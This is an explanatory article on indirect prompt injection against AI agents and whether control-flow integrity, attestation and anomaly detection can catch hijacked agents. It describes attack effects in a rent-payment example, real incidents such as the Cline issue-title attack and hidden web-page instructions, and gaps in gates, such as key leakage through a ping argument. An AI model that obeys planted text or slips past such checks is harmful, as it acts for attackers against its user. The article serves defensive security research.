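# Runtime integrity checks for detecting hijacked AI agents

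## How does injected text take over an AI agent?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or move money. During a task, the agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages and shared files. Anyone who can add words to that text can try to give the agent orders, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If the attempt succeeds, the agent has been hijacked, meaning it now acts for the attacker with whatever access the user gave it.

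Runtime integrity checks are one family of defences. The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where control-flow integrity halts a program that strays from execution paths permitted in advance, and attestation gives an outside party signed evidence of what a machine is running. Since about 2024, researchers have built similar checks for agents. How well these checks can work depends on what a hijack changes, which in turn depends on how an agent chooses its actions.

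### The agent loop

Suppose a tenant's AI assistant can access her email and bank account, and she asks it to read her landlord's invoice and pay it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, divides such an agent's work into six steps, two of them optional.

The request reaches the model together with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Some agents also fetch background documents at this point, and some have the model reason in writing before it acts. The model then outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. Here the call might be a mailbox search for the landlord's name. Software around the model runs the search and adds the landlord's email, with the invoice, to the context. The context is the running text from which the model computes everything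 it outputs. The loop then repeats. With the invoice in its context, the model outputs a payment call with the invoice's amount and account number. After the bank's confirmation comes back, the model finishes by writing the tenant a short summary.

An agent's trace is the record of its calls, their arguments and their results. This trace contains two calls, a search and a payment. No one specified that sequence in advance, and the model produced the payment call only after reading the invoice. That flexibility is why people use agents for errands like this one, but it also let the text of somebody else's email help determine what happened to the tenant's money.

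### Why the model has no reliable boundary

A conventional program takes in different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but an agent puts everything into one context. The system prompt, the tenant's request and the landlord's email all end up in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers place markers between the segments, but the model still processes everything as one text, as Wang and colleagues point out, and an outsider's words can imitate the user's or the developer's. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, made the same point at a conference in June 2026, saying that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

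Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into, say, a login form, and a careless program pastes it into a query that the database executes. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and then inserts the user's input as a value that the database will never parse as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why this solution does not work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from data, but English has no grammar that allows this. "Please pay within 14 days to the account below" is both a fact about the invoice and an instruction, and the model has been trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty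 and colleagues also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) reliably makes them do so.

Developers do lower the odds of a successful injection with training and filters, but few promise more than that. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of the team that protects Google's email and documents assistant, warns against treating injection as a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

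Telling the assistant to ignore the contents of all emails would not help the tenant either, because she wants it to take the amount and the account number from one. Wang and colleagues call tasks like hers context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds.

### Three effects on one payment

Text planted in the invoice can affect the agent's control flow (which actions run, in what order and under what conditions), its data flow (where the values in those actions come from and where they go), or something else.

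| Case | Tool calls | Who gets the rent | What the tenant reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Search mail, pay | Landlord | An accurate summary |
| Control-flow effect | Search mail, forward her mail to a stranger, pay | Landlord | A summary that leaves out the forwarding |
| Data-flow effect | Search mail, pay | Attacker | "Rent paid" |
| Text-only effect | Search mail, pay | Landlord | A false claim, for instance that next month's rent has gone up |

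These effects are not equally easy to detect by watching the agent. Forwarding mail has no place in paying a bill, so the extra call stands out even in a bare list of tool names. A changed account number doesn't appear in that list, because the calls are the ones the tenant asked for, in the right order, and only one argument differs. The planted text need not resemble an instruction. A wrong account number on an invoice is enough, and fraudsters used that trick on human clerks long before agents existed. With the text-only effect, every call and every argument is correct, and the harm comes later, if the tenant acts on what she has read. A real attack can combine several of these effects.

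### What the attacker can and cannot do

Narisetty and colleagues remark that researchers who disagree about whether a defence works are often assuming different attackers. Papers therefore state a threat model, which specifies what needs protecting, whom the system trusts, and what the attacker controls and knows. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, what needs protecting is the integrity of consequential actions (payments, messages, changes to files) and the confidentiality of the data the agent can access.

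It trusts the system prompt and the user's own message. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, the output of other agents and the agent's own stored memory from earlier sessions. The attacker controls at least one of these channels and needs no access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing this kind of attack, and stresses that the attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will look. For the tenant's assistant, the attacker could be a dishonest landlord, a thief who has broken into the landlord's mailbox, or a stranger with a convincing letterhead.

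The standard attacker also knows how the system works, including its defence, and can revise the planted text to get around it. This is called an adaptive attack. The assumption is reasonable because a defence that works only while it is secret is a poor way to protect something like a bank account. However, the attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the software that enforces the defence.

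Two of the trust assumptions are weaker than they seem. A user may paste a stranger's text into her own message, and the system will then treat it as hers. Wang and colleagues label the model's training data and the documents that some agents fetch from a database as partially trusted, but note that most papers treat both as trusted. Malicious tools are an even harder case.

### How researchers score a defence

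A defence has to stop attacks and leave the agent able to work, so researchers report at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. Either number alone can mislead. For example, an assistant that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't complete tasks that require reading email.

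Much of the field takes both numbers from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Across them, it provides 74 working tools, dummy data to use them on and 97 user tasks. One banking task, paying a bill stored in a text file, is very close to the tenant's errand. One of the attacker's goals in the same environment is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

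The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. This gives 629 security cases, with 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. In each case, the injected text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the state of the environment to check, for example, whether money was transferred or a message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. Checking with code works less well when an attack affects only the agent's text output, because code can't easily determine whether a summary is misleading.

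The benchmark reports benign utility, utility under attack and targeted attack success rate. Benign utility is the fraction of the 97 tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the fraction of the 629 attack cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect, so an agent that pays the bill but also empties the account gets no credit. Targeted attack success rate is the fraction of the same 629 cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

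In the original tests, on models from 2024, every agent solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced that to 8%. Those models are long out of date, but it still matters for interpreting the scores that the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can thus reflect incompetence as much as resistance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark partly addresses this by also letting researchers give the agent the attacker's goal as a user request, to see whether it can complete the task at all. By 2026, AgentDojo had grown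 to more than 900 pairs.

Debenedetti and colleagues meant their set of attacks to change over time, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Narisetty and colleagues complain that the evidence for published defences still comes mostly from tests against a fixed set. The success rate for a single attempt is also a poor guide to how often an attacker who can try again will succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, on which attacks in a coding test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

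### Injection outside the laboratory

Planted instructions are already on the public web, but they are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of a large web archive from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and then checked the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, so the true figure is presumably higher. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

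Most instructions injected into web pages have aims other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 4,000 meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 meant to expose bots and 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation. The instructions rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models were asked to summarise the pages, and compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup. Google published a similar search in April 2026 and judged the malicious examples unsophisticated, mostly the work of people running experiments or playing pranks, but the number of malicious examples had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

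Some site owners use injected text to get money. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report from the security company Zscaler, described a fake documentation page for a programming library. Hidden text on the page presented buying a three-dollar licence as a routine step in fixing an error. In the terms of the invoice example, the added payment is a control-flow effect. Zscaler built a test agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox on 26 models, four of which paid. It reported no confirmed case of an agent paying outside the test. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received real money, but in larger sums than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects these came from earlier frauds.

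The same report covers a counterfeit of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing models to treat it as genuine. The attack affected only the models' text output. Two of the 26 models identified the counterfeit as genuine in some set-ups, but none did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

The Cline attack of February 2026 did reach users. Cline is an AI coding tool with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with an account could file a report, the report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan showed on a copy of the project that a planted title could make the agent run an outsider's code, and traced a route from there to the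 credentials for publishing Cline. He reported this on 1 January, heard nothing, and went public on 9 February. The maintainers removed the agent that day but revoked the wrong credential. On 17 February, as GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms, an unauthorised party used a compromised credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

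The intruder probably got in through the bug-report agent, though this is a little less certain than that headline suggests. The flaw and the unauthorised release are both beyond doubt, but adnanthekhan writes only that the intruder "presumably" exploited the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) is more definite, attributing the theft of the credentials to injected issue titles and dating it to 27 January. It also classes the added software as benign and the whole affair as consistent with a researcher's demonstration.

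Planted text can also come from a source the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages addressed to AI agents. The messages contained requests for the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. To trace the messages, the developer repeated his requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate. The certificate was valid, which confirmed that the messages came from Alibaba but not that an agent should act on them.

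## What do control-flow integrity and attestation guarantee in ordinary software?

Outside data can also take over a conventional program, usually through a memory bug in C or C++ code. These languages let a program write past the end of the space it has set aside for input, so oversized input can overwrite neighbouring memory. That memory may hold a code pointer, the address of an instruction the program will jump to later. An attacker who overwrites the pointer chooses what the program does next.

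Modern processors can block the execution of anything stored as data, which stops the crudest version of this attack, where the input contains the attacker's own machine code. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program, running fragments of it in an order its programmers never intended. The program's code doesn't change, so checking that it is intact doesn't detect the attack. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) instead proposed checking the order in which the code runs.

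### The graph and its checks

The nodes of a program's control-flow graph are blocks of instructions, and its edges are the permitted moves from one block to another. Control-flow integrity (CFI) requires every run to follow the edges of a graph fixed in advance. Abadi and colleagues derived their graphs by analysing a program's machine code, but a graph can also come from source code, observed runs or a written policy.

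They illustrate the method with four short functions. `sort2` puts one list of numbers, `a`, in ascending order and another, `b`, in descending order. To do this it calls a general function, `sort`, twice, and each time passes a pointer to the comparison that `sort` should use. For `a` this is `lt` ("less than"), and for `b` it is `gt` ("greater than"). Leaving aside the return from `sort2` itself, the graph permits these moves:

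| From | To | What sets the destination | Label required |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort2`, first call | Start of `sort` | The code itself | None |
| `sort2`, second call | Start of `sort` | The code itself | None |
| `sort`, when it compares two numbers | Start of `lt` or `gt` | A pointer | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt`, on finishing | Just after the comparison call in `sort` | A return address | 23 |
| `sort`, on finishing | Just after the first or the second call in `sort2` | A return address | 55 |

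The first two moves need no check at runtime because their destinations are part of the code, which the attacker cannot change. The other three depend on an address that the program looks up at runtime. For these, a rewriting tool places an arbitrary numeric label at every permitted destination and adds code before every jump to check for the label. Before `sort` calls its comparison function, for example, the added code checks for the label 17 at the address in the pointer.

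Suppose an attacker has overwritten that pointer with the address of a library function that runs shell commands. The function's code is intact, but it lacks the label 17, so the program halts before running it. The same check stops jumps into the middle of a function, which some exploits depend on.

Label 55 is less precise because it marks two places in `sort2`. An attacker who overwrites the return address during the first call to `sort` could make the program resume after the second call, where the label also matches, so the program never sorts `b`. A fixed graph can't rule this out, since both edges are legitimate and the right one depends on which call is in progress. Abadi and colleagues therefore added a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses. Each call adds an address to it, and each return removes the latest one and jumps to it, so overwriting the ordinary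 copy has no effect.

### What the guarantee assumes

The attacker in this model can rewrite all of the program's data memory at any moment. Abadi and colleagues therefore need to assume that the labels occur nowhere else in the code, that the program cannot modify its own code, and that it cannot execute data. If the program could modify its code, an attacker could erase the checks, and if it could execute data, they could write new code with a valid label in front of it. The method also relies on a few processor registers, small stores inside the chip, that the attacker cannot alter.

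Under these assumptions, CFI provably limits every step from one machine state to the next. Either the attacker made the step, in which case memory may have changed but the program counter (the address of the next instruction) has not, or the new program counter is one that the graph allows after the old one. The proof covers a simplified machine, which Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) treat in detail in *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*. They did not attempt a proof for a real processor.

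The theorem does not guarantee that the program does what its user wants, as Abadi and colleagues acknowledge. Their checks defeated all the attacks in a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests, but would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which launched a command shell by exploiting a mistake in how software parsed its input. The checks would have allowed this because the program was permitted to take the path to that shell.

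The checks slowed calculation-heavy benchmark programs by 16% on average and 45% in the worst case. With the shadow stack, the average was 21%. Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect hardware support soon, but Intel and ARM have since added it to their processors, as *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes. Intel's version has a shadow stack and a special instruction that marks valid destinations for computed calls and jumps. ARM has a similar marker and protects return addresses by storing a short authentication code in their unused upper bits. Because Intel's marker carries no number, `sort` could call any marked function in the program, not only `lt` or `gt`.

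### Attestation at start-up

CFI acts inside one machine and gives outsiders no evidence that it is working. Attestation is meant to give a second party, called the verifier, evidence about a device that might be infected. The verifier first sends a challenge, which is a number it has not used before. A trusted component on the device then takes a measurement, usually a hash of the installed program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The component signs the measurement and the challenge together, using a key that the rest of the device cannot read. Finally, the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

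The signature stops infected software from forging a report, and the challenge stops it from replaying an old one. The trusted component might be a separate security chip or an isolated part of the main processor. Both protections depend on this component keeping the key secret, because malware that could read the key could sign any report.

A hash of the program describes what the device loaded, and a code-reuse attack leaves that unchanged. The hijacked device passes. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, therefore extended the measurement to the path that the program takes, which is now known as control-flow attestation. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, a review of both fields, compare the two kinds of runtime check with two older checks on a device's code:

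| | Code at start-up | Path while running |
|---|---|---|
| The device enforces the rule itself | Secure boot | Control-flow integrity |
| The device sends evidence to a verifier | Start-up attestation | Control-flow attestation |

### Attestation of the path

C-FLAT keeps a running hash. Each time the program leaves a node of its graph, the trusted component computes

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, nodeᵢ), starting from H₀ = 0.

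Suppose a program, simplified from an example by Abera and colleagues, checks in node 1 whether the user has logged in. It then runs a privileged routine in node 2 for logged-in users or an ordinary one in node 3 for guests, and ends in node 4. A logged-in user's run produces Hash(Hash(Hash(0, 1), 2), 4), and a guest's run produces Hash(Hash(Hash(0, 1), 3), 4). Each hash includes the previous one, so skipping, adding or reordering nodes changes the final result. The verifier computes the final hashes for all legitimate paths in advance and checks whether the one it receives is among them.

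An illegal jump produces a value that is not on the list. If the attacker instead changes the variable that records whether the user has logged in, a guest's run produces the first value, which is on the list. CFI would allow this run because the edge from node 1 to node 2 exists. The verifier can catch the attack only if it has information that the user was a guest.

Loops would make the list unmanageable, because every number of repetitions would give a different final hash. C-FLAT therefore treats each loop as a separate program. It sets the main hash aside when the program enters the loop and starts a new hash from zero for each pass. It counts how often the program takes each distinct route through the loop, then resumes the main hash when the program leaves. The signed report contains the main hash and a list of loop routes with their counts, so ten and a thousand repetitions of the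 same route differ only in the count. C-FLAT also matches returns to calls, for the same reason that CFI needs a shadow stack.

Abera and colleagues tested control-flow attestation on the control software of an open-source syringe pump, which has about 13,000 instructions and 332 edges in its control-flow graph, 20 of them loops. The main hash was the same for every dose, and the dose size appeared as a loop count. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to dispensing half a millilitre, which takes an hour at a typical medical flow rate.

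They then attacked the pump in three ways, and C-FLAT's reports exposed each attack. The first reused fragments of code to dispense liquid that nobody had requested, and produced an unknown hash. The second altered the stored dose, which left the path valid but changed the loop count. The third made the software register a key press that had not happened. This attack also showed up in a loop count, though Abera and colleagues assume that the verifier knows nobody pressed the key. To detect the second and third attacks, the verifier therefore needed an independent record of what the pump was supposed to do, as well as the signed report.

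The method suits small, single-purpose devices. Listing every legitimate path through a large program is an open problem, as Abera and colleagues acknowledge. Ammar and colleagues regard path attestation as ideal when the device sends a full log of the path its program took, but storing and transmitting that log takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. A compromised device may also send nothing. The verifier will then rightly distrust the device but have no record from which to find the cause. Some newer designs, which Ammar and colleagues call runtime auditing, ensure that the evidence always arrives.

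### Learning what is normal

An older approach needs no graph. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored only a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as opening a file or starting another program. They reasoned that a program does its damage through these calls. They recorded which calls tended to follow which in normal runs, then counted departures from that pattern in new runs.

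In the paper's worked example, the normal run consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (mmap maps a file or other data into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit.) For each call, the detector stores which calls came one, two and three places later. A new run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. A run of eight calls contains 7 pairs one place apart, 6 two places apart and 5 three places apart, 18 in all. Four of the new run's pairs never occurred in the normal run, such as open followed directly by open, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

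Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent it 112 messages covering as many kinds of normal use as possible and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. The database had only about 1,500 entries, which suggests that sendmail's behaviour was very regular. Other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% when compared with this database.

The successful attacks on sendmail were harder to distinguish. With the same window of six calls, their mismatch rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless mistake, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other forever, scored 1.8%. No single threshold would have caught every attack and ignored the mistake, and Forrest and colleagues did not set one. They had also composed the normal messages themselves, so they could not say how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a busy mail server.

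A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a failed CFI check. If the graph includes every legitimate control transfer, a failed check shows that something has gone wrong, whereas an unfamiliar sequence of system calls may come from a legitimate task that didn't come up during training. But the learned database can flag behaviour that a graph permits and the program doesn't normally show. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who used a stolen account and attacks that exploit timing while the program makes its usual calls.

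### Attacks that stay inside the rules

Nobody knows how to compute an exact control-flow graph for a complex program. Analysis tools therefore permit too many transfers rather than too few, since a missing edge would crash the program during legitimate use. In the original version of CFI, a computed call could go to any function whose address the program used somewhere. Some later versions were even looser so that they could run faster. In *Losing Control*, Conti, Crane and colleagues report that attackers can assemble arbitrary computations out of the extra transfers that these loose policies allow.

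Developers often measured a policy's precision by the average share of possible destinations it ruled out. *Control-Flow Bending*, by Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, shows why that measure can mislead. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, ruling out 99% of destinations still leaves 100,000, and an attacker needs only a few.

They also investigated whether an exact graph would solve the problem. In their idealised version of CFI, which nobody can actually build, the graph contains an edge only if some honest run uses it. The `sort2` program has exactly this kind of graph, and four ways of tampering with it give different results:

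| What the attacker overwrites | Label check | Shadow stack | Path attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pointer to `lt`, with a shell function | Stops it | No effect | Unknown path |
| The return address, to skip the second sort | Passes | Prevents it | Unknown path |
| The pointer to `lt`, with `gt` | Passes | No effect | Unknown path, if the list contains only real paths |
| The numbers in list `a` | Passes | No effect | Same as an honest run on other numbers |

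The third row shows control-flow bending, in which every jump follows a permitted edge but the program still does something its programmers ruled out. `sort` may call `gt`, but in a run without an attack it never does so while sorting `a`. The label check cannot detect the difference because it checks each jump without a record of earlier ones.

Carlini and colleagues examined six real programs with known bugs, including two web servers and a database client. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of them, even with the ideal graph. In the sixth, the web server Apache, CFI made that particular bug useless. For two of the five, they could not reproduce the original exploit and assumed that an attacker could write to memory. An attacker with that ability could run arbitrary code in all six programs without a shadow stack, and in three of them when a shadow stack was used.

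One of those three was smbclient, a program that takes typed commands and carries them out on a file server. Its graph has to permit everything a user might legitimately request, which includes most of what an attacker might want. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI adds almost nothing to a program like this. CFI was much more useful in the web server nginx, where the processes that handle visitors' requests have no permitted path to the function that launches other programs. With a shadow stack in place, an attacker therefore could not reach that function.

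The fourth row of the table is a data-only attack. A normal run could have produced the same sequence of instructions, and only the values are wrong. Abera and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a program reads from a buffer and sends the contents over a network. If an attacker redirects the buffer pointer to a private key, the program sends the key while following its normal path. They placed such attacks outside the scope of C-FLAT because the attacks don't change the path it records.

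System-call detectors have a corresponding weakness, called mimicry. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) modified an existing exploit so that it no longer triggered pH, a successor to Forrest's detector. The attacker in their study knows how the detector works and can estimate its database by observing the same software on another machine. The attacker then looks for a harmful sequence of calls that the database accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto also pointed out that almost all detectors of this kind ignored the arguments of the calls, so opening a software library to read it looked the same as opening the system's password file to change it.

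### How later work responded

Designers of system-call detectors began recording more about each call, including where in the program it came from and which functions were active at the time. This made mimicry harder, but *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, presented a way to evade these detectors too. Research on learning from system calls continues, recently in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (2026).

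One response was to make CFI more precise. The 2016 survey *Control-Flow Integrity*, which shares its title with the original paper, found that versions differed greatly in precision and that the more precise ones had only slightly higher runtime overhead. Adoption has been slower than that overhead might suggest. Ammar and colleagues note that few of the many academic designs have reached standard software build tools. *CFIghter* (2025) is designed to automate adding CFI to old C and C++ programs. Other work has extended path attestation to new hardware. *ENOLA* (2025) aims to reduce its overhead on microcontrollers, and *WarpGuard* (2026) is a step towards supporting programs that run partly on graphics processors.

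More precise control-flow integrity does not help against data-only attacks, so other researchers tried to prevent memory corruption itself. Languages such as Rust rule out most memory bugs before a program runs. For existing C programs, code-pointer integrity keeps code pointers in an isolated part of memory, where an overflow cannot reach them. But it leaves most ordinary data unprotected, and Carlini and colleagues expected that limited forms of control-flow bending would still be possible. Memory tagging, which ARM now supports in hardware, limits the damage from a bug to one part of memory.

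Data-flow integrity extends the idea behind CFI to values. It determines in advance which instructions may write each piece of data, and halts the program if any other instruction was the last to write a value. Data-flow attestation reports similar evidence to a verifier. Data-flow integrity could in principle catch the overwritten numbers in list `a`, but it too depends on an approximate graph, and Ammar and colleagues consider policies without gaps inherently difficult to achieve. It also checks only which instruction wrote a value, so numbers that were already false when they arrived through the program's normal input would pass, because the right instruction wrote them.

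## How far does the comparison between a program and an agent hold?

Programs and agents are most alike in how an attacker takes them over. A hijacked program jumps to instructions its programmers never meant it to run next, much as a hijacked agent makes a tool call its user never wanted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) therefore adapts control-flow integrity (CFI) to agents. Its version requires a control-flow plan, a program that exists before the run and determines each tool call from the results of earlier ones. The plan may depend only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted results can select a branch already in the plan but cannot add a new one.

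The other parts of CFI have counterparts too. For the tenant whose assistant pays her rent, they look like this:

| In a program | In an agent | In the rent errand |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, call or return | Choice of the next tool call | Paying after reading the invoice |
| Control-flow graph | Permitted sequences of tool calls | Search mail, pay once, stop |
| Check inserted before a jump | Gate that inspects each call before the tool runs | Blocks an attempt to forward mail |
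| Compiler or rewriting tool | Whoever writes the plan or policy | The developer, the tenant or a model |
| Memory the attacker can overwrite | Untrusted content | The landlord's email |

The gate is the easiest of these to build, because ordinary software already passes tool calls from the model to the tools. The graph is much harder to replace.

### No graph before the request

Abadi and colleagues derived their graphs from finished machine code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect composes a new one for each request. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of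 the issue, the agent needs a different policy, but its context may now contain text written by strangers. Clearing the context before writing the new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

A substitute for the graph must therefore be written afresh for each task, using only trusted information. It must exclude the attacker's calls without excluding any that the task needs. Some designs have a language model write it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes one such design, Controlvalve, in which a model writes a graph of permitted calls and a plain-language rule for each edge. During the task, ordinary code checks every action against the graph, and a model judges whether the action obeys the rule. If the graph or the rules are too permissive, the attacker's calls could be allowed throughout the task. Loose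 graphs also weaken ordinary CFI, but they result from the limits of program analysis rather than from a model's guess at what a sentence of English requires.

Even a perfect planner can't plan some tasks in full. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly read both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while running, as web pages do with scripts. Browsers manage the risk by checking where a script came from and restricting what it can access, but agents have no reliable equivalent of either measure.

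### What fixed SQL injection

Language also lacks the grammar that made parameterised queries possible. The history of SQL injection shows how much depended on that grammar.

Many programmers first tried to recognise malicious input, for example by searching it for SQL keywords. *AMNESIA* (Halfond and Orso, 2005) explains why this failed. Harmless input can contain words like "from" and "or", and attackers could disguise the keywords by encoding them differently. Halfond and Orso's tool worked much like CFI. It analysed an application's source code, built a model of every query the application could legitimately send, and blocked any query that didn't fit. In tests on seven web applications, it stopped all 1,470 attacks without blocking any of the 3,500 legitimate requests. The method relied on the source code containing the structure of every legitimate query, and no such code exists for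 an agent's tool calls.

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) defines command injection in terms of grammar. A parser turns a query into a tree, and legitimate input fills exactly one branch, of a type the programmer allowed, such as a single number. Input is an attack if it extends beyond its branch and changes the surrounding tree. The words "DROP TABLE employee" can be a command to delete a table or harmless text, depending on where they occur in the query, and the parser can always determine which.

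Parameterised queries made such checks largely unnecessary. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) dates the arrival of these queries in MySQL, a popular database, to 2004 and calls input filtering brittle by comparison. The alert also criticises companies for still selling software with the flaw two decades later. But the remedy works where developers use it, and Narisetty and colleagues see the same pattern of structural fixes working better than attempts to detect bad input in buffer overflows and in cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in a web page.

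Even in databases, parameterising a query protects only its structure. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* notes that an attacker can still replace one legal value with another that they have no right to use. For example, a parameterised payment instruction would send the rent to a thief if the thief's account number replaced the landlord's.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous when it is applied to agents. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it doesn't separate data from instructions. A confused deputy is a component that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects that with a language model they can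 only limit the damage, using safeguards outside the model.

An experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows how the same text can change from data into an instruction. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL, a design that fixes an agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent, because the models that wrote those plans never received it. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's own words. The notification agent therefore planned an extra step and emailed the data to an outside address, which the user hadn't asked for, even though every agent in the system followed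 its own plan.

A substitute for the missing grammar would need to record where each piece of text came from and specify which decisions an agent may base on text from that source. The record would also have to stay attached to the text when another agent reads it.

### Arguments that contain programs

In CFI, checking the destination of a jump greatly limits what can happen next, but checking only the name of the tool an agent calls may limit very little. If the tool runs shell commands, its argument is a small program, so a gate that approves the tool without examining the argument allows almost any action. The same problem arises with database queries, software patches and configuration files, which *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats as needing their own authorisation.

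Checking that a call is well formed doesn't solve this. Santos-Grueiro compared several checks on 192 cases. With only a format check, untrusted text still determined protected fields in every case, and the unauthorised actions ran. None ran when the gate also checked whether each value's source had the authority to set it.

A list of harmless commands can fail in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. A hijacked agent could leak secret keys through the command's argument.

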